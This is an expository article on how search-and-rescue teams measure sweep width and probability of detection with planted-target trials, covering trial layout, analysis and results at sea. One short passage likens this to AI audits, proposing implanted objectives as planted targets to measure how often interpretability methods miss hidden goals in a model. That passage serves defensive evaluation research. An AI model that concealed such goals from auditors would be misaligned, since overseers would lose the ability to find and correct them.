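# Measuring sweep width with planted targets, and applying the same trial design to interpretability methods

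## What sweep width is and what a trial has to measure

Sweep width is a length, usually in metres or nautical miles, that measures how well a given sensor, most often a pair of human eyes, finds a given object in given conditions. Coast guards, navies and land rescue teams estimate it in trials, where they put targets at known positions, send searchers past them, and record every hit and miss. When a search party finds nothing, planners use sweep width to estimate how likely the party would have been to find the missing person if that person had been in the area.

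The probability of detection, or POD, is the chance that a search finds the target if the target is in the area searched. The chance that the search succeeds is the POD multiplied by the probability that the target is in the area. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that a lost hiker is in a certain valley, and a team searches the valley and finds nobody. If the POD was 90%, the chance that the hiker is there falls to about 9%. If the POD was 25%, it falls only to about 43%. Planners therefore need to estimate the POD to decide where to send people the next day.

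On land, the probability of detection (POD) was mostly a guess. *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths for Land Searches* (Robe and Frost, 2002), a guide written for the U.S. National Search and Rescue Committee, describes planners who either made up a POD themselves or asked the searchers how likely they would have been to find the person. Robe and Frost regard such answers as unreliable at best. People are poor at estimating probabilities even when they are not judging their own work. Searchers can report what they found, where and when they found it, and what the ground and weather were like. The POD should come from those reports together with the results of trials.

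### Hits, misses and lateral range

A trial consists of detection opportunities. Each is one searcher passing one target, and it counts as a hit or a miss. The trial has to record misses as well as hits, because the detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many targets the searchers passed and didn't find.

Each opportunity also needs a distance. Robe and Frost log hits and misses alike against the lateral range, which is the distance from the searcher's track to the target at the closest point of approach. They don't use the distance at which the searcher spotted the target, because a miss has no such distance. Even for a hit, that distance is hard to interpret, since a searcher may have had the target in view for some time before noticing it, or may notice it only when looking back. Logging by lateral range deliberately discards a good deal of information. It records only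 whether the searcher detected the target while passing it, without separating the effects of where the searcher was looking, gaps in the leaves, rain and eyesight.

Plotting the share of hits against lateral range gives an estimate of the lateral range curve, p(x), which is the probability of detecting a target on one pass when its lateral range is x. By convention, x is negative to the left of the track and positive to the right. B. O. Koopman introduced both the curve and sweep width while working for the U.S. Navy during the Second World War. For a person searching by eye, p(x) is usually high near the track and falls off on both sides. Curves for other sensors can have different shapes. In *Search Theory*, Morse (1974) describes radar over rough seas, where false echoes can be worst straight ahead, so the chance of detection peaks off to the side.

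### Three readings of one number

The sweep width W is the area under the lateral range curve on both sides of the track:

W = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from x = −∞ to x = +∞

Since p(x) is a pure number and x is a length, W is a length.

Sweep width is defined as the area under the detection curve because, for a given density of objects, the average number a searcher finds depends only on that area. Suppose identical objects are scattered at random over a large region, about N per square kilometre, and a searcher walks through it in a straight line. For each kilometre walked, a thin strip of width dx at lateral range x holds about N dx objects, and the searcher finds a fraction p(x) of them. Adding up all the strips gives an average of N times W objects found per kilometre, where W is the area under p(x). With 100 objects per square kilometre and a W of 58 metres, the searcher should find 5.8 objects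 per kilometre, whether they all lie close to the track or some lie far out.

Another way to understand sweep width is to imagine a perfect searcher, who finds everything within a distance W/2 of the track and nothing beyond it. This searcher clears a swath exactly W wide, and so also finds N times W objects per kilometre. A real searcher's sweep width is thus the width of the swath that a perfect searcher would have to clear to find as many objects. Search theorists often say "effective" sweep width because no real searcher clears a swath like that.

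The remaining reading of sweep width compares the misses inside a boundary with the finds outside it. Robe and Frost draw a clean sweep that finds all 40 objects in its swath, beside a realistic pass that also finds 40 objects, spread over a wider band. On the realistic pass the searcher misses 11 objects inside the sweep width and finds 11 outside it. The two counts have to match. For any swath of width w centred on the track, the misses inside are proportional to w minus the area under the curve inside the swath, and the finds outside are proportional to the area under the curve outside it. These are equal only when w equals the total area under the curve, which is W. The argument requires the objects to be spread evenly over the ground, but it holds for a curve of any shape, and it is the basis of a simple method for finding W from trial data with a graph and some addition.

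### Why the maximum range does not settle it

Sweep width (W) depends on both how far away a searcher can detect objects and what fraction of them the searcher finds, though people new to the subject tend to assume that only distance matters. Robe and Frost illustrate this with two groups of searchers. One group finds every object within 50 feet of the track and none farther out. The other finds half the objects within 100 feet and none beyond that. The second group's band is twice as wide and holds twice as many objects, so both groups find the same number. W is therefore 100 feet for both, even though the second group's maximum detection range is twice as long. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), which J. R. Frost prepared to explain Koopman's mathematics to rescue planners, adds a sensor that reaches four times as far as the perfect one, finds a quarter of the objects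 it passes, and has the same W.

Koopman's own curve for visual search makes the point more sharply. He considered an observer in an aircraft looking for the wake of a ship, and supposed that the chance of seeing it in one glance falls off with the cube of the distance. For a straight pass this gives

p(x) = 1 − exp(−W² / 4πx²)

A target at a quarter of the sweep width from the track then has about a 72% chance of detection, a target at half the sweep width about 27%, and a target a full sweep width away about 8%. The curve never reaches zero, so on paper there is no maximum range at all, and yet W is finite. (Planners used this curve for half a century, although according to the U.S. Coast Guard nobody had confirmed it as a model of visual detection in any situation.)

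The maximum range gives only an upper limit for W, equal to twice that range. W reaches this limit only for a clean sweep and is nearly always well below it. A small, bright object may be visible from a long way off when the light and the gaps in the trees are right, but searchers may still find it less often, on average, than a bigger, duller one.

Until the late 1970s, Robe and Frost report, the Coast Guard's figures for life rafts and similar objects mostly reflected maximum detection ranges. The sweep widths that planners took from them were too large and the PODs too high. Overestimating POD is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads planners to give up too early on water that may still hold survivors. In 1978 the Coast Guard's research centre began more than twenty years of detection experiments with working crews, and the sweep width tables in the rescue manuals are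 based on them.

Range can still be some guide to W. The Potomac Management Group's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* (2006) repeats that no general formula links the two, but suggests that enough trials in one kind of environment might show a relation between W and the average distance at which the object comes into or goes out of view. Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, reported a robust empirical correlation from ten land experiments in North America. Such a correlation lets a planner estimate W where nobody has run a trial, but deriving it requires trials elsewhere.

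A trial has to record, for every opportunity, whether the searcher found the target and how far the target was from the searcher's track. It has to include targets so far out that searchers almost never see them, because the tails of the curve are part of the area. It also has to treat each combination of sensor, object and conditions separately, because each has its own sweep width. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) describes detection experiments that Jon Wartes, a land searcher, ran in 1974. He grouped very different objects together and analysed the results by the spacing between searchers instead of the distance from searcher to object. As a result, he got a relation between spacing and probability of detection (POD) that conflicts with search theory, and later writers on land search cited his work.

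The conditions also have to be like those of a real search. Morse recalls that the sweep width of radar planes hunting German submarines in the Second World War was a half to a third of what the manufacturer had claimed from laboratory measurements. The laboratory used a well-tuned set with an expert at the screen, whereas the planes had worn equipment and tired operators.

### From sweep width to probability of detection

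With W in hand, the planner's question becomes arithmetic. Robe and Frost work through a case. Three searchers spend five hours each looking for a missing person, at half a kilometre per hour, so together they cover 7.5 km of track. The segment they search has an area of 1.5 square kilometres. The sweep width is 58 metres, the same value that Robe and Frost's own trial gave for a black rubbish bag standing in for a person. Multiplying sweep width by track length gives the area effectively swept:

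0.058 km × 7.5 km = 0.435 km²

Coverage is that figure divided by the area searched:

0.435 km² / 1.5 km² = 0.29

And the POD follows from the coverage:

POD = 1 − exp(−coverage) = 1 − exp(−0.29) ≈ 25%

So fifteen hours of searching had a one in four chance of finding the person if they were there. A tired team asked to estimate its own chance would very likely have given a higher figure.

The formula assumes that the searchers' effort falls at random over the area, meaning that the position of each stretch of track is independent of the others. It also assumes that the target is motionless and equally likely to be anywhere in the segment. Some random effort is wasted because searchers cross some ground twice and never cross other ground. A coverage of 1.0, at which the area effectively swept equals the area searched, therefore gives a POD of only 63%. Returns diminish from the start. If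 the three searchers in the example repeated their search, their POD would rise to 44%, and to reach 79% they would need about 40 km of track instead of 7.5 km.

By the formula, two searches at half coverage do exactly as well as one at full coverage, because the chances of a miss multiply and exp(−C/2) squared is exp(−C). Some land searchers nevertheless believed that two light searches of an area find more than one thorough search with the same total effort. Robe and Frost point out that subjective PODs had allowed people to "prove" this by choosing generous figures for the light searches and a stingy one for the thorough search. They suspect that the belief made some real searches take longer and may have caused some to fail.

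Teams that can keep to evenly spaced parallel tracks do better than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on the shape of the lateral range curve. The U.S. Coast Guard paper calculates this amount for sensors that all have the same sweep width.

| Sensor (same W throughout) | Farthest detection | POD at coverage 0.5 | POD at coverage 1.0 | POD at coverage 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything in range, parallel tracks | W/2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
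| Finds half of everything in range, parallel tracks | W | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Finds a quarter of everything in range, parallel tracks | 2W | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Koopman's visual curve, parallel tracks | no limit | 47% | 79% | 99% |
| Any of these, effort at random | as above | 39% | 63% | 86% |

Two sensors with equal sweep widths find equal numbers of objects on a single pass through a large field of scattered objects. They may not be equally good at searching a bounded area in straight lines, and the paper warns that treating them as equivalent there can be very misleading. Sweep width alone determines the POD only when search effort is random. A trial that records the whole lateral range curve is therefore more useful than one that records only the area under it.

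The random formula is probably the right one for searches on foot. Terrain and undergrowth push searchers off their lines, and searchers also leave their lines to check a possible sighting or look behind a boulder. *The Theory of Search* treats the random curve as the least that an organised search should achieve. A search can still do worse if it has a systematic error, such as a pattern laid out for a stationary raft when the raft is drifting, because the searchers have not covered the area they think they have.

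### The same question about an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well, and nobody can read its goals directly from those numbers. An interpretability method is a technique that reads or alters a model's internal computation to learn what the model represents or pursues. An audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours, and may use interpretability methods. When an audit finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the auditors missed it. Without a POD for their methods, the auditors don't know how likely they were to miss something that was there, like the planner whose team found no one in the valley. An implanted objective is a goal or behaviour that experimenters train into a model on purpose, so that they know what an audit should find. It can serve the same purpose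 as a target that a trial team places in the woods.

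## Why targets are planted, and how a trial is laid out and run

Coast Guard crews see boats and ships on every patrol, so an obvious way to measure sweep width is to have them record their sightings. In September 1955 the U.S. Coast Guard told the crews of its aircraft and larger vessels to do this on a one-page form, which had spaces for the type of target, its distance and bearing, the height of the aircraft, the wind, the swell, the cloud and the visibility. The Coast Guard hoped for 8,000 to 10,000 reports and got 12,127. Richardson (1968), in *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)*, tried to calculate sweep widths from these reports.

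He kept the 3,861 reports that were definitely of something on the surface seen from an aircraft. The others came from ships or didn't make clear where the observer was. He also left out life rafts because crews had reported too few of them, although rafts are among the things a rescue crew most needs to find.

From the distance and bearing of each sighting he worked out its lateral range. That gave him f(x), the number of sightings at each lateral range x. To turn a count into a probability he had to divide it by D, the number of targets that the aircraft had passed at each lateral range, seen or unseen:

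p(x) = f(x) / D

W = (2 / D) × ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = ∞

Nobody knew D, because no form recorded a target that a crew had passed and missed. Richardson found no way to infer it from the shape of the distributions, so he set D equal to the highest sighting frequency in each distribution. D can't be lower than that, since crews can't sight more targets than are there, so the result is an upper bound on W. This assumes that crews missed nothing at the best lateral range. If they saw only half the targets at that range, the true sweep width is half of what he calculated.

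The formula also gives an answer when there is almost no data. For large ships seen from 2,000 to 3,000 feet in the worst visibility, he calculated a sweep width of 2.0 nautical miles from one sighting. A single sighting in any of his mile-wide bands would give the same figure.

Another problem was that the 1955 instruction let crews choose which sightings to report. It asked for a form on "each sighting deemed to be advantageous to the program". A crew might report a ship at fifteen miles and ignore one at two, or the reverse, and no one could tell from the forms.

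Richardson knew that his figures tended to be too high. For almost every entry in the rescue manual's table, he recommended the smaller of his own value and the existing one. But the existing values mostly reflected maximum detection ranges, so he was often choosing the smaller of two overestimates. The two tables agreed better than he expected, but this is weak evidence that either was right, because both were made without counting misses.

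*Analysis of Visual Detection Performance for 16-Foot Boat and Life Raft Targets* (Edwards, Mazour and colleagues, 1980) makes the same criticism of the sighting reports used for the manual's last update. Those reports were 23 years old by then, so they were probably the ones Richardson used. They omitted misses, and the evaluation also took no account of how long the lookouts had been on watch or what kind of craft they were in.

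### What changed in 1978

In September 1978 the Coast Guard's research centre began placing the targets itself. Most of the work took place in Block Island Sound, off the coast of New England. Each morning a vessel towed small open boats (and, in later trials, life rafts) into the search area and anchored them at planned positions. Cutters, smaller boats, helicopters and aeroplanes then searched for them.

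Planting the targets solves Richardson's problem because the experimenters choose D and therefore know it. They can also decide how many targets lie close to the track and how many lie far out, which ensures they have data at every distance that matters. But the method requires many hours of searching for planted boats. Four trials between September 1978 and October 1979 took about 530 hours of searching, or about 1,450 hours including the crews' travel time, and produced 2,234 detection opportunities.

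Land rescue teams, mostly volunteers, can't spend that much, so Robe and Frost wrote a procedure that a local team can run in a day or two with cheap targets, a map and a satellite navigation receiver. Robe had run more than a dozen of the Coast Guard's detection trials, and the land procedure follows the same logic. Koester, Cooper and colleagues then tested and refined the procedure in five trials, two in Virginia and one each in New Mexico, Washington State and California (*Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, 2004).

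### One environment and a few kinds of target

The organisers first choose ground that resembles the places where they carry out real searches, with the same terrain and vegetation all along the track. If half the track crossed open meadow and half ran through thick forest, most of the detections at long range would come from the meadow and most of the misses at close range from the forest, and the resulting curve would describe neither. Robe and Frost also warn against varying several factors in one trial because each extra factor divides the data. For example, 300 detection opportunities spread over three kinds of forest leave only 100 for each. If the weather changes radically in the middle of the day, they treat what follows as a separate trial.

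The procedure measures individual searchers, not teams, because a team's result would depend on how far apart its members walk as well as on how well each of them sees. Wartes's 1974 trials mixed these two effects.

The track should take between one and four hours to walk at normal search speed. In less than an hour, people barely settle into searching. The length of the day sets the upper limit. If searchers set off one after another from seven in the morning until three in the afternoon, and each needs four hours, the last one finishes at seven in the evening. Organisers can use an existing trail or mark a route across country with tape. A trail is less work, but search teams train their members to concentrate on the trail when they follow one, and the trial tests how they search the ground on both sides. In the briefing, organisers have to tell searchers to treat the trail only as a guide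 and to scan as far out as they could reasonably see a person.

Targets should look like what searchers would look for on a real search, either a person lying or sitting still or something a person might drop. Two types of target are best, and three at most. With only one, searchers soon adjust their eyes to that object and ignore everything else, which they couldn't do on a real search. Using many types leaves too few opportunities to detect each one.

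Robe and Frost allowed almost anything the size and shape of a person as a target. Koester and colleagues instead built standard adult-sized figures in high-, medium- and low-visibility colours, for one to four dollars each. They based the figures on human dimensions and on records from real searches, including the colours lost people wore. Standard figures let researchers compare trials in different forests.

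These targets do not move or call out, so the sweep width applies to someone who is unconscious or unable to respond. It will usually be too low for someone who hears the searchers and shouts.

### How far out the targets should go

The farthest targets should lie where searchers almost never see them. Placing them much farther out would waste most of the searchers' day on predictable misses. To choose a limit before the trial, the organisers measure the average maximum detection range (AMDR) for each type of target.

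One person can measure the AMDR in a few minutes. They place a target at a typical spot, usually on the track, walk away until they can no longer see it, and note the distance by counting paces. They carry on for another 50 to 100 metres, move about 45 degrees clockwise around the target, and walk back towards it until it comes into view, which gives a second distance. They then leave again at 45 degrees to that line and repeat the process until they have eight distances in eight directions, four from losing sight of the target and four from catching sight of it. The AMDR is the average of the eight.

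Using eight directions keeps a single large tree or gap from determining the result. The walker still has to use some judgment. For example, they should keep walking if the target disappears because they have stepped into a hollow and it would probably reappear on the far side.

Robe and Frost use the AMDR only as a guide for placing targets. The procedure puts them on either side of the track, at distances up to 1.5 times the AMDR of the most visible type. The AMDR doesn't estimate how well searchers will do, because the person measuring it knows that there is a target and where it is, and looks for nothing else.

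The AMDR measurement can still be wrong. In their own trial near Logan, West Virginia, the researchers measured the AMDR for the rubbish bag at only one spot. The figure was apparently too low, and searchers still found about half of the farthest bags. The researchers therefore recommend measuring it at several points along the track. They also recommend checking the results after the first day. If searchers have found more than 10% of the farthest targets, the organisers should move the targets, using a limit of twice the AMDR, before the next group sets out.

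### Choosing the positions

Suppose the track is 6 km long, and the AMDR is 75 metres for target type A and 100 metres for type B. The organisers divide the track into sections of 300 metres, which is three times the larger AMDR. In each section they pick a random point within 100 metres of the middle, then a random distance of up to 150 metres to the left or right of the track. In this example, the target is type A if that distance is an odd number of metres and type B if it is even. Robe and Frost give the first five positions this produced.

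| Section | Distance along the track | Distance from the track | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 m | 82 m right | B |
| 2 | 542 m | 47 m left | A |
| 3 | 786 m | 69 m right | A |
| 4 | 1,033 m | 22 m left | B |
| 5 | 1,320 m | 45 m left | A |

The spacing along the track lets the analyst tell which target a searcher has reported. Under these rules, neighbouring targets are at least 100 metres apart along the track, and 300 metres apart on average. If they were much closer, a shout of "something blue, over there" could refer to either, and the analyst would have to guess which was the hit and which was the miss.

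The positions are random because someone placing targets by eye tends to pick spots that seem fair or cunning, and searchers can learn that person's habits. The organisers can safely use the odd-or-even trick for one choice, but if they also used it on the same numbers to choose between left and right, every target of one type would end up on the same side. Robe and Frost advise using separate strings of random numbers for the position along the track, the distance from it and the type of target.

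Random placement can also leave gaps. With ten targets at random distances, there is about a one in nine chance that none falls in the fifth of the band nearest the track, which would leave the trial with no data from where searchers should do best. Repeating the trial with new positions eventually fills such gaps. Organisers who can't repeat it could divide the band into strips and draw one random distance within each. This method, called stratified random placement, spreads targets across the whole band while keeping their exact positions unpredictable.

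A trial uses between 10 and 40 targets. Each section holds one target or none, so a track 30 times as long as the AMDR has room for up to 10 targets, and a track 120 times as long has room for up to 40. Because the number can fall anywhere in this range, searchers who have heard about an earlier trial can't work out how many targets to expect.

### Putting the targets out

Two people usually place each target. One walks the track with a satellite receiver, stops where the track passes closest to the chosen position, and points toward it. The other leaves the track some way from that point, so that trampled ground doesn't reveal the position. They pace out the target's distance from the track, then walk parallel to the track until they are in line with the first person's arm. They put the target down there, whether or not they think anyone could see it.

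That is hard to do faithfully, because organisers are tempted to move a target into view when it lands behind a boulder and seems wasted. Boulders also hide lost people, so if the organisers moved every hidden target into the open, they would measure a sweep width for a forest without boulders.

Pacing the distance from the track is also more reliable than using the receiver alone. In 2002 these receivers were nominally accurate to about 15 metres, or 3 metres with a correction signal. An error of 15 metres hardly matters for a position along a 6 km track, but it is far too large for a target that should lie 20 metres from the track.

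Organisers should leave a target position empty if it falls at a sharp bend in the track, because a searcher can see a target there from two stretches of the track, which gives it two lateral ranges. At Logan, one glove was hidden from one stretch of trail 28 metres away but plainly visible from another 41 metres away.

When the last searcher has finished, the organisers collect the targets. If a target is missing and nobody knows when it disappeared, they discard all the data for it, because some of the searchers who missed it may have passed after it was gone.

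### Sending the searchers through

Searchers go one at a time, each followed by a recorder. The organisers leave enough time between searchers that none can see or hear the one in front, because seeing that person stop and point would reveal where a target is. On a loop, the organisers can double the data by starting people in both directions at once, as long as each searcher meets only about one other an hour and they don't talk about what they have found.

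The searchers should come from the people who would turn out for a real search, not just from the keenest. The organisers can describe the targets or simply ask for reports of anything out of the ordinary, but they have to brief everyone the same way and record which briefing they used, since people find a thing more easily when they know what it looks like.

Much of the briefing is meant to keep searchers from doing better than they normally would. The trial is meant to measure ordinary performance, but volunteers who know that someone is counting tend to treat it as a contest. So the organisers say they won't use the results to judge individuals. They don't reveal how many targets there are until everyone has finished, even to people who have already walked the track. A searcher who knew there were twelve might stop trying after the twelfth, or slow down towards the end to hunt for the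 last one. Robe and Frost suggest telling those who ask for their score that if they followed the instructions and didn't cheat, they performed perfectly.

Searchers have to stay on the track and keep a steady pace, without using binoculars. They should call out whenever they see something they would normally investigate, even if they aren't sure what it is. The trial measures first sightings, and searchers who left the track to check one would pass other targets at unplanned distances.

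To report an object, the searcher points to it, describes it, and gives its clock-face direction and estimated distance. The recorder writes down the time first, and also notes the time at every marked reference point. Recorders avoid giving any sign of where the targets are, because slowing down near one, or looking disappointed as the searcher walks past it, would alert the searcher and turn misses into hits.

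### Working out what each searcher saw

After the trial, the analyst reconstructs every pass on a map. The reference points are never more than 150 metres apart, and the analyst assumes the searcher walked at a constant speed between them. If someone passed one flag at 10:00 and the next, 120 metres on, at 10:04, then a report at 10:01 came from about 30 metres past the first flag. The analyst then draws a line from that point in the reported direction and checks whether it leads to a target that fits the description. Searchers in all five trials that Koester and colleagues ran averaged about 1.75 km/h, so a one-minute error in the recorder's notes would misplace the searcher by roughly 30 metres.

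The analyst uses the searcher's estimate of distance only to match the report to a target, then records the lateral range the organisers measured when they placed that target. Every target the searcher passed without a matching report counts as a miss at its known lateral range.

Some reports match no planted target. The analyst can note these false reports but leaves them out of the sweep width calculation, which is correct because POD concerns only targets that are there. On a real search, though, someone has to go and check every false report. A searcher who calls out at every odd-looking stump may find a few more targets than a cautious one, and so have a larger sweep width, but also take up far more of the team's time. Two groups with the same sweep width could therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are, and only the notes on false reports would show it.

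Robe and Frost also ask for details that one trial can't make use of, such as the searcher's age, height, eyesight and tiredness, the slope of the ground, the density of the undergrowth and the angle of the sun. If it rains steadily throughout a trial, nobody can tell from that trial alone how the rain affected the results, but someone can work it out later by comparing trials if other teams have kept the same records on dry days.

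### How many opportunities are enough

The number of opportunities for a type of target is the number of those targets multiplied by the number of searchers. Robe and Frost advise 250 to 500 opportunities for each type, and several trials in the same conditions before anyone relies fully on the result. Koester and colleagues, whose counts ran from 128 to 434, later found that the estimates settled after about 100 opportunities. If 100 is enough, a small team with ten targets of one type needs ten searchers instead of twenty-five or more, and many more teams could run a trial.

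If the targets are spread evenly across the band and searchers find half of them, the standard error is roughly 10% of the sweep width after 100 independent detection opportunities and 5% after 400. An error of 10% is probably good enough for planning a search, since using a sweep width measured in a different forest could easily introduce a larger one.

But the opportunities aren't independent. Thirty searchers passing ten targets make 300 opportunities, and so do ten searchers passing thirty targets, but the first trial has data at only ten distances from the track. If one of those ten targets lies in a sunny clearing, it is easier for all thirty searchers to see, and sending more people past it makes the estimate steadier without making it more accurate. So if an estimate stops changing after 100 opportunities, that shows only that it is steady, unless the later opportunities include targets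 in new places. Moving the targets and running the trial again, as older advice recommends, deals with this problem. If an organiser has to choose, more targets will improve the curve, while more searchers will give a better picture of the team.

### How trials at sea differ

Nobody can flag a trail at sea. The crews that Edwards and colleagues studied flew or steered their own search patterns, as they would on a real mission, and often strayed from them. In the spring 1979 trial, the average maximum deviation from the planned track was 1.9 nautical miles for boats steering by compass, speed and radar, and 2.7 nautical miles for aeroplanes using an older radio navigation system. These deviations are comparable to the sweep widths, so many of the lateral range figures would have been meaningless if the analysts had measured them from the planned tracks.

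The analysts tracked the searchers by microwave instead. A station on shore sent a pulse to a responder on the boat or aircraft. The responder's reply went back to that station and also triggered a second station, which sent its own pulse to the first. The analysts converted the two delays into distances and used them to calculate the searcher's position. They took a fix every three to five minutes for vessels and every minute for aircraft. When the system failed, they reconstructed the tracks from other navigation records.

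They estimated that the error in lateral range was usually 0.1 nautical miles or less, with no bias. Such errors blur the curve a little, but if the targets are evenly spread, the area under it, and therefore W, stays the same on average.

Timing mattered even more at sea than on land. Every crew set their watches by the vessel in charge before the search began. An aeroplane at 145 knots travels 2.4 nautical miles in a minute, so a watch that was off by a minute could turn a hit on one target into a false report near another.

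Real rafts drift, but the planted boats and rafts were anchored. They could still move, so the tracking system recorded their positions in the morning and again at the end of the day, and the analysts threw out any target that had shifted. Only 12 of the 2,234 opportunities involved drifting rafts, in a small trial off Florida that the Coast Guard added to a study of drift. So these sea trials, like the ones on land, measure how well people see a target at a known distance. The planner has to work out separately where a drifting raft has gone.

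The searchers were serving Coast Guard crews, and real emergencies sometimes called them away. Each crew received an exercise order by message a day ahead. An observer on board recorded the sightings and made sure the crew didn't turn aside to look more closely at something, or cross the area before the search began. Boats and helicopters generally changed crews daily, and cutters and aeroplanes weekly. Without this rotation, the results might have reflected one crew's sharp eyesight rather than the type of craft.

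The research centre also tried to separate the effects it was studying from those of other factors. Different kinds of craft searched on the same day, in the same weather. Each craft made one fast search and one slow one, and the order alternated from craft to craft. If all the slow searches had come first, tired lookouts in the afternoon would have made high speed seem worse than it was.

Edwards and colleagues aimed for about six opportunities an hour, because more targets would have kept the lookouts unnaturally busy, even though they would have produced data faster. The totals work out at a little over four opportunities per hour of searching, which is still far more than a lookout would have on a real search for one missing boat.

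The weather was the only thing the experimenters couldn't arrange, and the trials produced almost no data for winds above 20 knots, swells above 4 feet or visibility below 5 nautical miles. After four trials, Edwards and colleagues doubted they would ever collect much data in such conditions. They recommended trying to predict performance in bad weather by analysis, and taking measurements whenever a chance came up.

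## What changes sweep width, and how far a measured value carries

Planners need a sweep width for the weather, craft and target in their own search. The 2,234 detection opportunities from the Coast Guard's trials of 1978 and 1979 were too few to draw a separate lateral range curve for every combination of wind, swell, cloud, visibility, craft and colour. Edwards and colleagues therefore fitted four equations, one for each pairing of searcher (surface craft or aircraft) and target (boat or life raft). Each equation used every opportunity for its pairing, so hits and misses in both windy and calm weather helped to estimate the effect of wind.

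They used logistic regression, which gives the probability of detection on one pass as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = a₀ + a₁ × (lateral range) + a₂ × (wind speed) + a₃ × (cloud cover) + …

A computer calculates the coefficients that best fit the recorded hits and misses. A condition that makes targets harder to see gets a negative coefficient. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether the searchers were on a cutter, are entered as 1 or 0.

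For any one set of conditions, everything except distance adds up to a constant A, and a becomes A − Bx, where x is the lateral range and B sets how fast detection falls off. Gross, Wallace and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of Night Vision Goggles (NVG) for Maritime Search and Rescue*, used the same kind of equation for searches at night and worked out the area under it:

W = (2 / B) × ln(1 + exp(A))

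In their example, A is 2.2 and B is 4 per nautical mile, so a target on the track has a 90% chance of detection and W is 1.15 nautical miles. If the analysts had underestimated B by 20%, W would have been 25% too high.

### Wind, weather and tired lookouts

The table gives Edwards and colleagues' sweep widths, in nautical miles, for a white 16-foot boat after two hours of searching. The cutters were 82- or 95-foot patrol vessels, and the rescue boats were 41 or 44 feet long. The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

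| Wind | Swell | Cloud | Cutter | Rescue boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | none | clear | 5.7 ± 0.6 | 4.7 ± 0.7 |
| 10 knots | 2 feet | clear | 3.7 ± 0.5 | 2.6 ± 0.4 |
| 10 knots | 2 feet | overcast | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| 15 knots | 3 feet | overcast | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.3 |
| 20 knots | 4 feet | overcast | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |

A cutter's sweep width in the bottom row is less than a sixth of its value in the top row. By the random formula, a track that gives a coverage of 1.0 on the calm day has a POD of 63%, while the same track in the worst weather has a POD of about 15%. Cutters did better than rescue boats throughout, as expected, since they are steadier, their lookouts stand higher, and they had four people looking at a time instead of two.

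Life rafts followed a similar pattern. For an orange raft with a canopy, a cutter's sweep width fell from 6.1 nautical miles in the calmest conditions to 3.1 with a 10-knot wind, a 2-foot swell and full cloud cover. In good conditions, these rafts were somewhat easier to find than the much longer white boats, perhaps because the rafts stand 3.8 feet out of the water and the boats only 1.7.

Edwards and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effects of wind and swell, because each extra foot of swell generally came with about 5 knots more wind. Both could plausibly affect sweep width. A 3-foot swell can completely hide a low boat in a trough, and wind makes whitecaps, which look like small boats and interrupt a lookout's scanning.

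According to the rescue manual of the time, a little wind helped because glassy water reflects the sun and clouds, and sweep width peaked at about 10 knots. The fitted equation couldn't have shown such a peak, because it only allows detection to steadily rise or steadily fall as wind increases, so the raw counts are a better check. When surface craft passed within a mile of a 16-foot boat, their crews found it 26 times out of 28 in winds up to 5 knots, 35 out of 41 at 5 to 10 knots, 34 out of 42 at 10 to 15, and 7 out of 14 at 15 to 20. These counts show no sign of a peak at 10 knots, although the lowest band combines dead calm with a light breeze.

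The manual's sweep widths also kept growing as visibility improved, up to 50 nautical miles. For surface craft looking for boats, Edwards and colleagues found no significant effect of visibility between 5 and 20 miles. They suggest that once visibility is about twice the sweep width, further improvement hardly helps. This is weak evidence about fog, because only 29 of those 642 opportunities came with visibility of 5 miles or less. Visibility did matter for rafts. A cutter's chance of detecting a canopied raft two miles from its track, in otherwise good conditions, fell from 95% to 66% when visibility dropped from 15 miles to 5.

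Lookouts also got worse as a search went on. In poor conditions, the sweep width of surface craft fell by nearly half over five hours. For helicopter crews looking for boats, it fell by a similar share in three hours, mostly because they found fewer boats far from the track. Two to three miles out, they found 22 of 39 boats in the first hour of searching, 5 of 26 in the second and 1 of 10 in the third. Helicopter crews looking for rafts showed no such decline, and the only explanation Edwards and colleagues gave was that the raft data were sparser.

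Cutters, boats and helicopters lost no sweep width when they searched faster. Aeroplanes did, but they also covered more track in the same time, so between 120 and 200 knots they still effectively swept about 430 to 450 square nautical miles an hour.

### Two helicopters at night

By the late 1990s the Coast Guard had sweep widths for HH-60J helicopter crews using night vision goggles, which amplify faint light, and wanted to know whether the HH-65A helicopter needed its own tables. Gross and colleagues ran three series of flights in 1997 and 1998, off Florida, on Lake Huron and in Block Island Sound. The targets were anchored rafts, skiffs (small open boats) and shop mannequins in lifejackets. The HH-65A crews had 1,651 detection opportunities and detected the target in 682 of them.

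To compare the helicopters fairly, Gross and colleagues used only searches without artificial light and adjusted both sets of results to the same conditions. The table gives some of the resulting sweep widths in nautical miles, with 68% confidence intervals. "Excellent" means a bright moon, 1-foot waves and 15 miles of visibility. "Poor" means no moon, 5-foot waves, many whitecaps and 1 mile of visibility.

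| Conditions | Target | HH-65A | HH-60J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Six-person raft | 1.91 (1.48–2.35) | 1.43 (1.13–1.73) |
| Excellent | Person in the water | 0.27 (0.23–0.31) | 0.23 (0.19–0.28) |
| Good, no moon | Six-person raft | 0.95 (0.80–1.10) | 0.77 (0.61–0.92) |
| Good, no moon | Person in the water | 0.11 (0.10–0.13) | 0.10 (0.08–0.13) |
| Poor | Six-person raft | 0.26 (0.17–0.34) | 0.22 (0.13–0.31) |
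| Poor | Person in the water | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) |

The HH-65A's sweep width is equal or higher in all twenty combinations of target and conditions that Gross and colleagues compared, but the intervals overlap every time. They concluded that the two helicopters didn't differ significantly and could share one set of tables.

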